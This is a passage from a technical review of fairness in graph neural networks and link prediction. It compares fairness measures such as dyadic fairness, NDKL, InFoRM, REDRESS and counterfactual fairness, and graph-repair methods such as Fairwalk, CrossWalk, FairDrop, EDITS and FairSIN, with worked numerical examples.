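Actual differences can be much larger than these limits suggest. In Qian and colleagues' artificial network Syn-1, the GCN was far more accurate for the combinations of group and label with the most neighbours. Subramonian and colleagues didn't compare social groups, so their tests can't show how often degree bias harms one group more than another.

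### How recommendations become training data

When a platform uses link prediction to recommend contacts, it shows each user the highest-scoring people, and some users accept the suggestions. The next model then learns from a network that includes these new ties. *Link recommendations* (2022) calls this the recommendation cycle.

The cycle also affects the training examples of pairs who aren't connected. Two people who never see each other's profiles are unlikely to connect, and the next model may treat the missing tie as evidence that they are a poor match. The platform could avoid some of this by recording which suggestions it showed, so that it can tell rejected suggestions from ones users never saw.

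Stoica and colleagues proved that recommendations can widen a gap over time. They extended the growth model so that some new ties come from two-step random walks, which tend to lead to well-connected people. If both groups have the same homophily, the minority's share of ties settles below its share of the population, and recommendations lower it further. The minority's share of the most connected people also shrinks faster. Its overall share of ties still settles at a constant, so in this model the feedback loop doesn't push the minority out altogether. Stoica also notes that when homophily differs enough between groups, recommendations can instead amplify an advantage for the minority.

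### Equal rates for pairs

In 2021, Li and colleagues proposed dyadic fairness, under which a model should predict links at the same rate for pairs (dyads) within groups and pairs between groups.

Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, point out that this can hide the neglect of one group, because pairs within group A and pairs within group B count together. The table shows two invented models that each recommend 80 of the same 400 pairs.

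| Model | A–A pairs (of 100) | B–B pairs (of 100) | A–B pairs (of 200) | Rate within groups | Rate between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20% | 20% |
| Second | 40 | 0 | 40 | 20% | 20% |

Both models satisfy dyadic fairness exactly, but the second never recommends a link between two members of B. On a professional network, this could mean that women get no suggestions of other women even though the measured fairness gap is zero.

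The rates also ignore order. If the first model put all its B–B pairs at the bottom of the list, few users would scroll far enough to see them. Mattos and colleagues therefore recommend a measure from research on ranking, NDKL:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\,D_{KL}(\hat{\pi}_k \,\|\, \pi).$$

Here $\pi$ contains the shares of A–A, B–B and A–B edges in the original network, and $\hat{\pi}_k$ contains their shares among the first $k$ recommendations. $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two sets of shares differ, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to one. If the original shares are 25%, 25% and 50%, a list that matches them has a $D_{KL}$ of zero. The second model's list, with 50%, 0% and 50%, has a $D_{KL}$ of 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35.

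A low NDKL means only that recommendations preserve the existing mix. In the example with a 20% minority, about 9% of edges join two minority members, and a list with the same share would get a perfect score.

### Repeating the experiment

Mattos and colleagues also proposed MORAL, a method that builds a list with a low NDKL. It trains a separate link predictor for each of the three types of pair and ranks the pairs within each type by score. It then fills the final list one place at a time, choosing the type that brings the list's mix of types closest to the original network's and adding the highest-scoring remaining pair of that type.

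In August 2026, four researchers at the University of Amsterdam published *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, an attempt to reproduce the results. The public code lacked NDKL and the procedure for splitting the data. The original team sent its NDKL code on request, but it didn't quite match the formula in the original paper. That paper also didn't explain how to choose the unconnected pairs that a model needs as negative examples.

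The public code also had errors. It computed the target shares from individual people's labels instead of edge types, and it measured the dyadic gap using the group of only one person in each pair. MORAL's central step compared raw counts when it should have compared shares. The Amsterdam researchers corrected these errors and wrote the missing parts of the code.

The reproduced version of MORAL worked about as well as the original paper reported, or better, on most datasets. But DetConstSort, a competing method, improved far more. It also reorders a list to control each group's share. Precision in the next table is the share of the first 1,000 recommendations that are real ties.

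| Dataset | Method | NDKL, original | NDKL, repeated | Precision, original | Precision, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | MORAL | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| German Credit | DetConstSort | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| NBA | MORAL | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| NBA | DetConstSort | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Pokec-z | MORAL | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Pokec-z | DetConstSort | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

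In the repeated experiment, MORAL and DetConstSort both reordered scores from the same three predictors, so much of MORAL's original advantage seems to have come from a poor run of DetConstSort. MORAL still did better on a second measure, the sum of the differences between each pair type's share of attention and its target share. On Pokec-z, this sum was 0.001 for MORAL and 0.116 for DetConstSort.

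The study also confirmed that the dyadic gap barely changes when recommendations shift from one group's internal pairs to the other's. This is partly because the researchers compared the average scores of within-group and between-group pairs already in the top 1,000, where scores tend to be similarly high. Their measure doesn't count how many pairs of each kind made the list. But the invented models above show that the original criticism also holds for a gap in rates.

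The precision figures are weak evidence of how well the methods would work on a platform. The researchers sampled unconnected pairs so that each type had the same share as among the real ties, which makes it easier to build a list with the right mix. A platform with as many users as Pokec-z would have to choose from over two billion pairs. The NBA test set is small, with a tenth of the network's 7,434 edges, or about 743. If the list came from that test set, no method could get a precision much above 0.74, so the reported 0.75 is probably the maximum. The researchers attribute the lower score on NBA to a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but there may have been no trade-off.

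The researchers built artificial networks of 1,000 people, with minorities of 5% to 50%, and varied each group's homophily separately to see how the results depend on who links to whom. MORAL's lists strayed furthest from the target mix when about 60% of edges joined members of the same group. The disparity was smaller at higher levels, where some types of pair were scarce and the lists had less room to vary. Precision tended to fall as homophily rose, because some of the three predictors had few examples to learn from. The researchers warn that the disparity could peak at a different level in real networks, because the simulated people had random features unrelated to their group.

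It is also unclear what mixing pattern the study's Pokec-z results represent. One of its tables implies that 95% of edges join people of the same group, and another gives 45%. The 95% figure matches the share Dai and Wang report when people are grouped by region, but the study lists gender as the sensitive attribute.

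## Which measures of fairness take the graph into account?

ΔSP and ΔEO compare groups without using the connections between people. Suppose a model approves every applicant in group A but rejects four of the eight in group B, although everyone would repay. Both gaps are 50 percentage points. If group B consists of two separate circles of four mutual friends, the rejections could all fall in one circle or be split between the two, and neither gap would change.

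| Rejections | First circle (of 4) | Second circle (of 4) | Rejected friends of each rejected person (of 3) | ΔSP | ΔEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Clustered | 4 | 0 | 3 | 50 | 50 |

In the second row, nobody in one circle of friends gets a loan or has a friend who got one, yet neither gap changes.

An analyst could compute the gaps separately for people with different mixes of neighbours, as Loveland and colleagues did. They point out that a network's overall homophily can hide a lot of variation. On Pokec, for example, some users have neighbours who are mostly unlike them. *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, a 2023 survey, proposes a score based on the entropy of the groups among each person's neighbours, which is zero when all the neighbours belong to one group. The score describes the graph before anyone trains a model. In the example, everyone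 in B has friends only in B, so the score is the same in both rows.

### Similar people, similar predictions

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly, whatever groups they belong to. Kang, He and colleagues (2020), in *InFoRM*, apply this idea to graphs. They start from a similarity $S_{ij}$ for each pair of people and limit how far the pair's results $Y_i$ and $Y_j$ may differ:

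$$\|Y_i - Y_j\|^2 \le \frac{\epsilon}{S_{ij}}.$$

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the same for everyone, so more similar people must get closer results. Because this is hard to satisfy for every pair, they also define a total:

$$\text{Bias}(Y,S) = \text{Tr}(Y^\top L_S Y) = \sum_{i<j} S_{ij}\,\|Y_i - Y_j\|^2.$$

$L_S$ is the graph Laplacian of the similarities, a matrix with each person's total similarity to others on the diagonal and $-S_{ij}$ everywhere else. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If each person has a single score, $Y^\top L_S Y$ is already one number.

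Suppose a model gives Ana, Bea and Carl scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Pair | Similarity | Difference in score | Similarity × squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Bea | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.128 |
| Bea and Carl | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Ana and Carl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

The bias is 0.183. The matrix gives the same answer:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.5 & 0.4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.0 & -0.8 & -0.2\\ -0.8 & 1.3 & -0.5\\ -0.2 & -0.5 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9\\0.5\\0.4\end{pmatrix} = 0.183.$$

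Ana and Carl have the largest difference in score, but Ana and Bea contribute most of the bias because they are more alike. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, only Ana and Bea exceed their limit.

The total depends on the scale of the scores, so halving every score cuts the bias to a quarter without changing the order of the applicants. Like ΔSP, the bias is zero for a constant classifier.

Kang and colleagues show how to lower the bias by changing the graph, the model or the finished results. The last option needs no access to the model. It replaces the original results $\bar{Y}$ with the solution $Y^*$ of

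$$(I + \alpha L_S)\,Y^* = \bar{Y},$$

which pulls similar people's results together, more strongly for larger $\alpha$. They tested it on PageRank, which ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them. The bias fell by 27% to 49%, and at least 39 of the original top 50 nodes stayed there. But the five test networks include one of proteins and one of official Facebook pages. The results show that the algorithm lowers the measure, and say little about whether it treats people more fairly.

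### Comparing rankings instead of distances

Dong, Kang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Individual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks* that a single tolerance is hard to choose, because similarities and results are on different scales. A single tolerance also ignores how a person's results compare with everyone else's. Suppose the limit for two pairs of people is 25. One person is paired with the person whose results are closest to theirs, but the pair breaks the rule because those results are 30 away. Another is paired with the person whose results are second furthest from theirs, but the pair passes because those results are only 20 away.

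Their method, REDRESS, ranks everyone else twice for each person, once by similarity to that person and once by closeness of results. The two rankings should agree. They do for Ana and Carl in the example above. Bea is more similar to Ana than to Carl, but her score is closer to Carl's, so her rankings disagree.

A computer can't easily train a model on rankings, because a small change in a score usually leaves the order as it was. REDRESS therefore turns each comparison into a probability. The predicted chance that person $i$ is closer to $j$ than to $m$ is

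$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\hat{s}_{ij} - \hat{s}_{im})}},$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the similarity of two people's results and $\alpha$ here sets how sharply the probability responds. If we define $\hat{s}$ as one minus the difference in score and set $\alpha$ to 1, the chance that Bea is closer to Ana than to Carl is 43%. It should be 100%, so the model gets a penalty. Penalties are larger for mistakes that matter more to the top of the list, and the final version compares only each person's top ten or so.

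The two measures can give conflicting results. If the model scored Ana, Bea and Carl at 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1, all three pairs of lists would match, but the InFoRM bias would rise from 0.183 to 0.415.

Dong and colleagues tested REDRESS with NDCG@10, which is 100% when the top ten places in two ranked lists match perfectly. In a network of physicists, when similarity was based on the researchers' features, REDRESS raised a GCN's score from 34.8% to 43.6% and barely changed the accuracy. When similarity was based on shared co-authors, the score rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. They report this as a 23% improvement, but the lists still had almost nothing in common.

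### When individual fairness preserves a group gap

A model can satisfy individual fairness and still treat groups differently if the similarity measure counts their members as dissimilar. In the first example, suppose that two people count as similar only if they are friends, and that approvals score 1 and rejections score 0. The scattered rejections have an InFoRM bias of 8, because eight friendships join an approved person to a rejected one. The clustered rejections have a bias of zero, so rejecting an entire circle of friends counts as fairer by this measure.

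Correcting for individual fairness can also widen a group gap. Suppose three people in group A are all friends with each other, three people in group B are too, and no one has a friend in the other group. Each pair of friends has a similarity of 1, and every other pair has a similarity of 0. The lender approves scores of at least 0.5 and applies the InFoRM correction with $\alpha = 0.5$, the setting Kang and colleagues used.

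| | Scores in A | Scores in B | InFoRM bias | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.48 | 33 |
| After | 0.68, 0.60, 0.52 | 0.48, 0.40, 0.32 | 0.08 | 100 |

The correction cuts the bias by 84%, but now everyone in A gets a loan and nobody in B does. It brings friends' scores closer together but doesn't change the difference between the groups' average scores, because no friendship connects the groups.

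The correction would narrow the gap in average scores if members of different groups had some similarity to each other. With $n$ people in each group and a similarity of $q$ between members of different groups, it divides the gap by $1 + 2\alpha nq$. In the example, a $q$ of 0.1 would reduce the gap from 0.20 to about 0.15.

Some researchers compare levels of individual fairness between groups. *GRAPHGINI* (2024) warns that optimising individual fairness alone can leave one group with much more of it than another, and requires the levels to be equal. Requiring equal levels doesn't solve the problem above, because both groups there have the same InFoRM bias before and after the correction. *Bridging the Fairness Divide* (2024) makes a similar criticism of an earlier method, GUIDE, and aims for both individual fairness within each group and fairness between groups.

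Large gaps also occur in practice. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (2024) reports a ΔSP of 1 to 34 points across seven datasets for models trained with InFoRM. Using InFoRM therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap, though these results don't show that it caused the gaps.

### Changing one person's group or everyone's

Counterfactual fairness asks what a model would have predicted for the same person if she had belonged to another group. Under the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), the prediction must have the same distribution in both cases:

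$$P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s} = y \mid X = x, S = s) = P(\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s'} = y \mid X = x, S = s).$$

$S$ is now the person's group, $X$ is her other features, and $\hat{Y}_{S \leftarrow s'}$ is the prediction if her group had been $s'$. Her other features may also change if group membership influences them.

Agarwal and colleagues use a simpler test for their training method, NIFTY. They flip one person's sensitive attribute, keep everything else the same, and count how often the predicted label changes. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Fair Node Representations with Graph Counterfactual Fairness*, argue that this test misses how the groups of a person's neighbours can influence her prediction, and how her own group can influence her features and connections. Their criterion, graph counterfactual fairness, requires each person's representation to have the same distribution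 whichever groups the people in the network belong to, after accounting for how those groups would change features and connections.

A graph of two people shows the difference. Ana and Bea are friends and both belong to group 1. The model approves anyone who has a friend in group 1, and people become friends only within their own group.

| Case | Ana's group | Bea's group | Friends? | Decision on Ana |
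|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 1 | 1 | Yes | Approve |
| Change Ana's group only | 0 | 1 | Yes | Approve |
| Change Bea's group only | 1 | 0 | Yes | Reject |
| Change Ana's group and let ties adjust | 0 | 1 | No | Reject |
| Change both groups | 0 | 0 | Yes | Reject |

The model passes the first test perfectly, since changing only Bea's group doesn't affect the decision on Bea either. It fails the second test even though it doesn't use an applicant's own group.

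An even easier way to pass the first test is to delete the sensitive attribute from the data, since flipping a column that the model isn't given can't change a prediction. But the tests on Pokec showed that profiles and friendships can still reveal the deleted attribute.

Agarwal and colleagues' results confirm that a model can score well on this test and still have a large gap between groups. The table shows three of their fifteen comparisons. GraphSAGE and JK are GNN designs that preserve more of a person's own information than a standard GCN does.

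| Dataset and model | Labels changed by flip, without NIFTY | With NIFTY | ΔSP, without NIFTY | ΔSP, with NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, GraphSAGE | 8.4% | 0.0% | 23.8 | 6.1 |
| Bail, GraphSAGE | 6.4% | 0.5% | 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Credit Defaulter, JK | 6.0% | 0.02% | 12.7 | 11.8 |

On average, NIFTY lowered ΔSP by 44%. On Bail, though, ΔSP rose for GraphSAGE, and ΔEO rose from 2.2 to 5.2 points.

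### Testing a changed network

Ma and colleagues built GEAR to meet their stricter criterion. For each person, GEAR takes a small part of the network containing her and the people most important to her. A second neural network then generates versions of this part with her group or her neighbours' groups changed. GEAR trains the main model to represent her the same way in every version.

There are $2^n$ ways to assign the $n$ people in a network to two groups, too many to check. Ma and colleagues therefore put 0%, 50% or 100% of people in one group, generated new features and edges, and measured how many predictions changed.

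| Dataset | Model | Predictions changed | ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial network | GraphSAGE | 17.2% | 5.3 |
| Artificial network | NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 14.7% | 4.8 |
| Artificial network | GEAR | 0.2% | 6.4 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 8.8% | 8.6 |
| Bail | NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 1.3% | 4.7 |
| Bail | GEAR | 0.3% | 5.8 |
| Credit Defaulter | GraphSAGE | 6.2% | 10.9 |
| Credit Defaulter | NIFTY with GraphSAGE | 0.4% | 9.4 |
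| Credit Defaulter | GEAR | 0.1% | 10.4 |

NIFTY barely helped on the artificial network, which supports the argument that flipping one person's attribute isn't enough. GEAR was also slightly more accurate than GraphSAGE there, though the task may have made this easy. Neighbours' groups were supposed to influence the labels, but if the random weights in the published formula have the usual variance of one, switching everyone's group would change only about 3% of labels.

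The evidence from Bail and Credit Defaulter is weaker because nobody knows the true causes in these datasets. Ma and colleagues assumed that changing a person's group shifts each feature by the difference between the group averages. They then fitted a rule to predict which edges would form. They justified this by citing the effect of race on friendships and neighbourhoods, but the edges in both datasets only link similar records. One could instead recompute the edges with the original similarity rule.

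The result on Credit Defaulter also suggests that the assumed causal model is wrong. In that model, nothing influences a person's group, so group is unrelated to anything it doesn't affect. If predictions don't respond to group, each prediction should be equally common in both groups, and ΔSP should be close to zero. GEAR's predictions almost never changed with group, yet its ΔSP was 10.4 points. The age groups probably differ in ways that shifting the averages doesn't capture.

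### Another group, but the same friends?

Changing someone's race while keeping everything else fixed, including her friends, is a reasonable way to test whether a lender uses race directly. It resembles sending the lender two applications that differ only in the applicant's race. But if race has affected whom she knows, and the lender uses her friends' records, this comparison leaves out part of the disadvantage.

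*Simulating counterfactuals* (2023) discusses a version of counterfactual fairness that makes this choice explicit. In its recruitment example, changing an applicant's gender may also change her first name, but not her education, because education directly affects job performance. Similarly, a lender who keeps an applicant's friends fixed treats those connections as a legitimate reason for a decision. That may be easier to defend when the connection is a shared business than when it is a childhood friendship.

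The comparison can also be unrealistic. On Pokec-z, a typical user has 18 friends, about 17 of them in her own region. Changing only her region leaves her with about 17 friends in the other region. Few people in the data are like that, so the model's prediction for her is largely guesswork.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) criticise both approaches in *Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual*. They argue that flipping an attribute ignores its effects on other features and ties, and that GEAR has no real counterfactuals against which to check the networks it generates. They instead look for a real person from the other group who has the same label and a similar representation.

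Matching each person with a real person from another group makes the comparison realistic, but a match isn't the same person in another group. *Counterfactual Fairness* distinguishes its definition from comparisons between different individuals with matching features. Guo and colleagues' causal model also treats group and label as independent, which doesn't fit datasets such as Bail, where the share of positive labels differs by group.

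A prediction satisfies the original definition of counterfactual fairness if it uses only information that the sensitive attribute doesn't influence, according to a lemma that *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) restates. This could severely restrict a GNN. If group membership affects who becomes friends, the model may have to ignore friendships altogether.

### When one person's treatment affects another

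In causal inference, interference means that one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Vaccination is the standard example, because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect her friends. Without interference, each person has two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, but under interference her outcome can depend on everyone's treatment. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) writes this outcome as $Y_i(a_i, \mathbf{z})$, where $a_i$ is person $i$'s group and $\mathbf{z}$ lists the treatments of all $n$ people.

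For a fairness criterion, it matters whether one person's effect on another occurs in the model or in the world. A GNN uses Bea's features to compute its prediction for Ana, and an auditor who has the model can measure this effect by changing Bea's features and running the model again. The auditor can't learn from this test whether Bea's loan affects Ana's actual ability to repay.

Suppose Ana and Bea run a shop together, and Ana can repay only if Bea also gets a loan. If the lender approves both, Ana repays and counts in ΔEO. If it approves only Ana, she defaults and doesn't count. Ana's true label, and therefore the set of people compared in ΔEO, depends on the decision about Bea. Individual fairness has a similar problem, because two similar applicants with identical loans can fare differently if only one has a business partner who was rejected.

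Researchers usually make the problem manageable by limiting who can affect whom. *COPF* (2026), which deals with changing networks, assumes that an outcome depends only on recent treatments within a set number of steps in the graph, and it reduces those treatments to a summary. For a person with 18 friends, there are $2^{19}$, or 524,288, combinations of her own treatment and theirs, but only 38 combinations of her own treatment and the number of treated friends. Summarizing makes estimation possible, but the estimate will be wrong if it matters which friends were treated.

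### Who decides what counts as similar?

Individual fairness leaves the definition of similarity open, which *Counterfactual Fairness* calls both a strength, because the idea can then fit many settings, and a weakness. *Towards Cohesion-Fairness Harmony* (2024) lists features, the graph and domain experts as possible sources of similarity. Dong and colleagues write that people usually determine similarity for the problem at hand, but their own experiments used standard formulas.

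The choice of similarity measure can affect a fairness score more than a fairness correction does. On a network of academic papers, Dong and colleagues' uncorrected GCN had an NDCG@10 of 47% when they based similarity on the papers' features and 25% when they based it on links, though the model and its accuracy were the same. The REDRESS correction changed these scores by two to four points.

Experts can't judge the similarity of every pair of users in a network as large as Pokec-z. *FairExpand* (Salganik, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says it is often unrealistic to assume that similarities are known for all pairs, and proposes a method for when only some are known.

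The measures also differ in whether they need group membership, which lenders may not have.

| Measure | Needs group membership? | What else someone must know | Main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps by type of neighbourhood | Yes | Ties, and labels for ΔEO | Where to divide the types |
| InFoRM | No | How similar people are | Similarity and tolerance |
| REDRESS | No | Who is most similar to each person | Similarity and length of list |
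| Flipping one person's attribute | Yes | How to run the model on altered data | What to keep fixed |
| Graph counterfactual fairness | Yes | How groups affect features and ties | Causal model |
| Fairness under interference | Yes | How decisions affect other people | Who can affect whom |

An outside auditor would need only the decisions, groups, labels and ties to use the first measure. The last two depend on causal claims that the data alone usually can't confirm, so an auditor and a lender could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

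## Which methods repair the graph before a model is trained?

Some methods change only the model's input. They reweight, delete or add edges, or alter the features, and anyone can then train an ordinary model on the result. Most try to reduce how much averaging reveals about group membership, mainly by changing the share $h$ of a person's neighbours who belong to her own group and sometimes by changing her number of neighbours, $d$. All the methods below require data on which group people belong to.

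### Random walks that cross between groups

DeepWalk and its successor node2vec learn a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each person from random walks along the edges. In a segregated network, most walks stay within one group, so the embeddings separate the groups.

*Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) changes how the walk picks its next step. An ordinary walk moves to any neighbour with equal probability. Fairwalk first picks one of the groups found among the neighbours, each with equal probability, and then picks a random neighbour from that group. If Ana has nine friends in her own group and one in the other, an ordinary walk moves from her to each friend 10% of the time. Fairwalk moves to the one friend in the other group 50% of the time and to each of the nine about 5.6% of the time.

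Rahman and colleagues tested this on Instagram users in London and Los Angeles, with an edge wherever two users followed each other. They used software to infer gender and race from profile pictures, so the group labels are guesses. They recommended new contacts and measured how much the recommendation rate varied between types of pair, such as two women or a man and a woman. The variance fell by at least 61% in both cities. Variance is in squared units, so a 61% drop is only a 38% drop in the standard deviation.

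Their second measure compares each group's share of recommendations with an equal share, whatever the group's size. In Los Angeles, 21.9% of users were classed as African. Judging by the measure's published values, they made up 21.8% of an average user's recommendations under node2vec and 27.9% under Fairwalk. Node2vec therefore closely matched the group's share of users, and Fairwalk is fairer only if each of the three groups should get a third of the recommendations. Fairwalk also predicted real friendships less well, recommending fewer of those that the researchers had held back as a test. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that Fairwalk departs from the network's biased growth.

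Fairwalk does nothing for a person whose friends all belong to her own group, which is common in segregated networks. On Pokec-n, the average user has 0.73 friends from the other region, so about 48% of users would have none even if those friendships were spread at random.

Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2021), in *CrossWalk*, address this by steering walks towards the boundary between groups. They first send out ordinary walks from each person $u$ and record the share of visits that go to other groups, $m(u)$. A new walk at person $v$ then moves to a friend $u$ in her own group with probability

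$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{m(u)^p}{\sum_{z} m(z)^p},$$

where $z$ runs over all of $v$'s friends in her own group. With two groups, the formula for friends in the other group is the same except that $\alpha$ replaces $1-\alpha$. If $v$ has no such friends, the fraction alone gives the probability. A larger $p$ pulls the walk more strongly towards the boundary.

In the next table, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 2. In the second row, all ten of Ana's friends belong to her own group, but one has $m = 0.4$ and the other nine have $m = 0.1$.

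| Ana's friends | Next step | Ordinary walk | Fairwalk | CrossWalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine in her group, one in the other | To the friend in the other group | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten in her group | To the friend nearest the boundary | 10% | 10% | 64% |

The formula can still be undefined for people deep inside a group, because every $m$ is zero when no test walk from any of a person's friends leaves the group.

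In a Twitter network of 3,560 people grouped by political leaning, Khajehnejad and colleagues chose 40 people to start spreading a message and simulated how far it would travel. Compared with DeepWalk, Fairwalk made the groups' chances of receiving the message more unequal, while CrossWalk made them more equal and helped the message reach more people overall.

The value of $\alpha$ needs care because, as the researchers point out, any value below the share of a person's friends who belong to other groups makes crossing less likely. They used $\alpha = 0.5$ on a Facebook network of students at Rice University, with 344 students aged 20 in one group and 97 aged 18 or 19 in the other. By their edge counts, 63% of the younger students' ties go to the older group, while 11% of the older students' ties go to the younger group. CrossWalk therefore makes crossing less likely for a younger student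 with this mix of friends, and much more likely for older students.

### Dropping edges within groups

Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, delete edges at random, and delete those within groups more often. Each pass through the training data uses a new random copy of the graph. The copy keeps an edge between groups with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$ and an edge within a group with probability $\tfrac12-\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ this is ordinary random deletion of half the edges, and at $\delta = \tfrac12$ every edge within a group disappears. The expected share of same-group edges becomes roughly

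$$h' = \frac{h(\tfrac12-\delta)}{h(\tfrac12-\delta) + (1-h)(\tfrac12+\delta)}.$$

Spinelli and colleagues used $\delta = 0.25$ in their main tests. This setting keeps 75% of edges between groups and 25% of edges within them. The table shows the effect on people with 16 neighbours. Averaging over neighbours multiplies the standardised gap between two groups of equal size by $(2h-1)\sqrt{d}$, which is listed in the last two columns.

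| $h$ before | $h$ after | Neighbours after | Factor before | Factor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 57% | 5.6 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 75% | 50% | 6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 25% | 8 | 0 | 1.4, reversed |

In the first row, much of the improvement comes from having fewer neighbours, which also makes their average a noisier predictor of anything else. The last row is worse after the repair because FairDrop at this setting turns a balanced network into one where people mostly link to the other group. The right $\delta$ therefore depends on the network.

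FairDrop's first reported results for link prediction were modest. On Cora, a citation network in which a paper's topic stood in for a sensitive attribute, a plain GCN had a gap of 53.5 points between predicted link rates for same-topic and cross-topic pairs. Deleting edges at random raised the gap to 56.4, and FairDrop lowered it to 52.9, with standard deviations of about 2.5. Accuracy was 81.0% for the plain GCN and 82.4% with either kind of deletion.

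FairDrop did much better at hiding group membership in embeddings. In a network of computer scientists on five continents, a neural network scored 74% at identifying a researcher's continent from Fairwalk embeddings, but only 34% from FairDrop embeddings. Guessing would score 20%. Accuracy at predicting co-authorship fell from 93.5% to 88.1%. Spinelli and colleagues didn't test Pokec, German Credit or Bail. They also note that FairDrop treats all edges within a group as equally dispensable, although some matter more than others.

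### Changing features and edges together

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *EDITS*, start from a measure of bias in the data and then change both features and edges to reduce it. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which one group's values would have to move to match the other's. If three people in one group have the values 1, 2 and 3 and three in the other have 2, 3 and 6, the distance is (1 + 1 + 3)/3, or about 1.7. Attribute bias is this distance averaged over all features. Structural bias is the same average after the features have spread along the edges:

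$$R = (\beta_1 P + \beta_2 P^2 + \dots + \beta_H P^H)\,X.$$

$X$ contains the features, and multiplying it by $P$ mixes each person's values with her neighbours'. The weights $\beta$ are usually smaller for more distant people.

EDITS then repeats three steps. Small neural networks estimate the distance between the groups, both before and after the features spread. The method next gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1, and finally sets a chosen number of the lowest weights to zero. It also adjusts the matrix of edges, $\tilde{A}$, to minimise

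$$\mathcal{L}_1 + \mu_3\|\tilde{A}-A\|_F^2 + \mu_4\|\tilde{A}\|_1.$$

The first term is the estimated distance, the second penalises departures from the original edges $A$, and the third favours a graph with few edges. At the end, the node pairs whose values changed most gain or lose an edge.

The table shows the results for a GCN, with AUC in percent.

| Dataset | Attribute bias | Structural bias | ΔSP before | ΔSP after | AUC before | AUC after |
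|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | −23% | −10% | 5.7 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 67.4 |
| Pokec-n | −22% | −14% | 3.4 | 0.9 | 63.2 | 61.8 |
| German Credit | −62% | −66% | 43.1 | 2.0 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| Credit Defaulter | −77% | −47% | 12.9 | 9.1 | 73.6 | 70.2 |
| Bail | −59% | −53% | 7.9 | 5.4 | 86.9 | 86.0 |

Every gap fell, and Dong and colleagues conclude that this consistency validates their measures. But the gaps did not shrink in proportion to the bias. On Credit Defaulter, both kinds of bias fell by about half or more and ΔSP fell by 29%, while on Pokec-z, structural bias fell by a tenth and ΔSP fell by 52%.

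One reason may be that the distance does not account for how much people vary within each group. Suppose two groups of equal size have means of 0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, everyone has 16 neighbours, and $h$ is 0.95. Replacing each person's value with half their own plus half their neighbours' average reduces the Wasserstein distance from 0.20 to 0.19. But the groups become easier to tell apart (the AUC rises from 0.56 to 0.60) because differences within each group shrink faster than the gap between the means.

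On German Credit, the repaired GCN had an F1 score of 82.4%, which is what approving everyone would give if 70% of the test set were good risks. Together with a ΔEO of 0.6 points, this suggests that the model approved nearly all applicants, although its AUC shows that it could still rank them.

EDITS is also hard to run on large graphs because it considers every pair of people. For Pokec-z's 67,797 users, a single matrix of all pairs takes about 18 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Dong and colleagues used the small versions of the Pokec graphs, which they made by removing people with incomplete profiles.

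### Adding information from the other group

In *FairSIN* (2024), Yang, Liu and colleagues argued that deleting edges or hiding features removes not only the signs of a friend's group but also information that helps with the prediction. They proposed instead to cancel those signs by adding information from neighbours in the other group.

The simplest version multiplies the weight of every edge between groups by $1+\delta$. With $\delta = 2$, these edges count three times as much as others, the same ratio as in FairDrop's tests, but everyone keeps all their neighbours. This preserves more of the useful signal, but also more of the group signal. In the example with 16 neighbours and $h = 0.95$, averaging multiplies the gap between groups by about 2.7, compared with 1.5 under FairDrop, because averaging over more neighbours cancels more individual variation.

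On Pokec-n, the weights would have to be very large. An average user has 15.8 friends in their own region and 0.73 in the other, so balancing the two groups would take a $\delta$ of about 21, but Yang and colleagues tried values only up to 10.

A second version changes the features. It computes the average features of each person's neighbours in the other group and trains a small neural network to predict that average from the person's own features $x_i$. Everyone, including people with no such neighbours, then gets the new features

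$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \delta\,\text{MLP}(x_i).$$

If the groups' means are $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the prediction is right on average, the new means are $\pm(1-\delta)\mu$. They are equal at $\delta = 1$, but when $\delta > 1$ the groups can be told apart again, with the signs of their means reversed.

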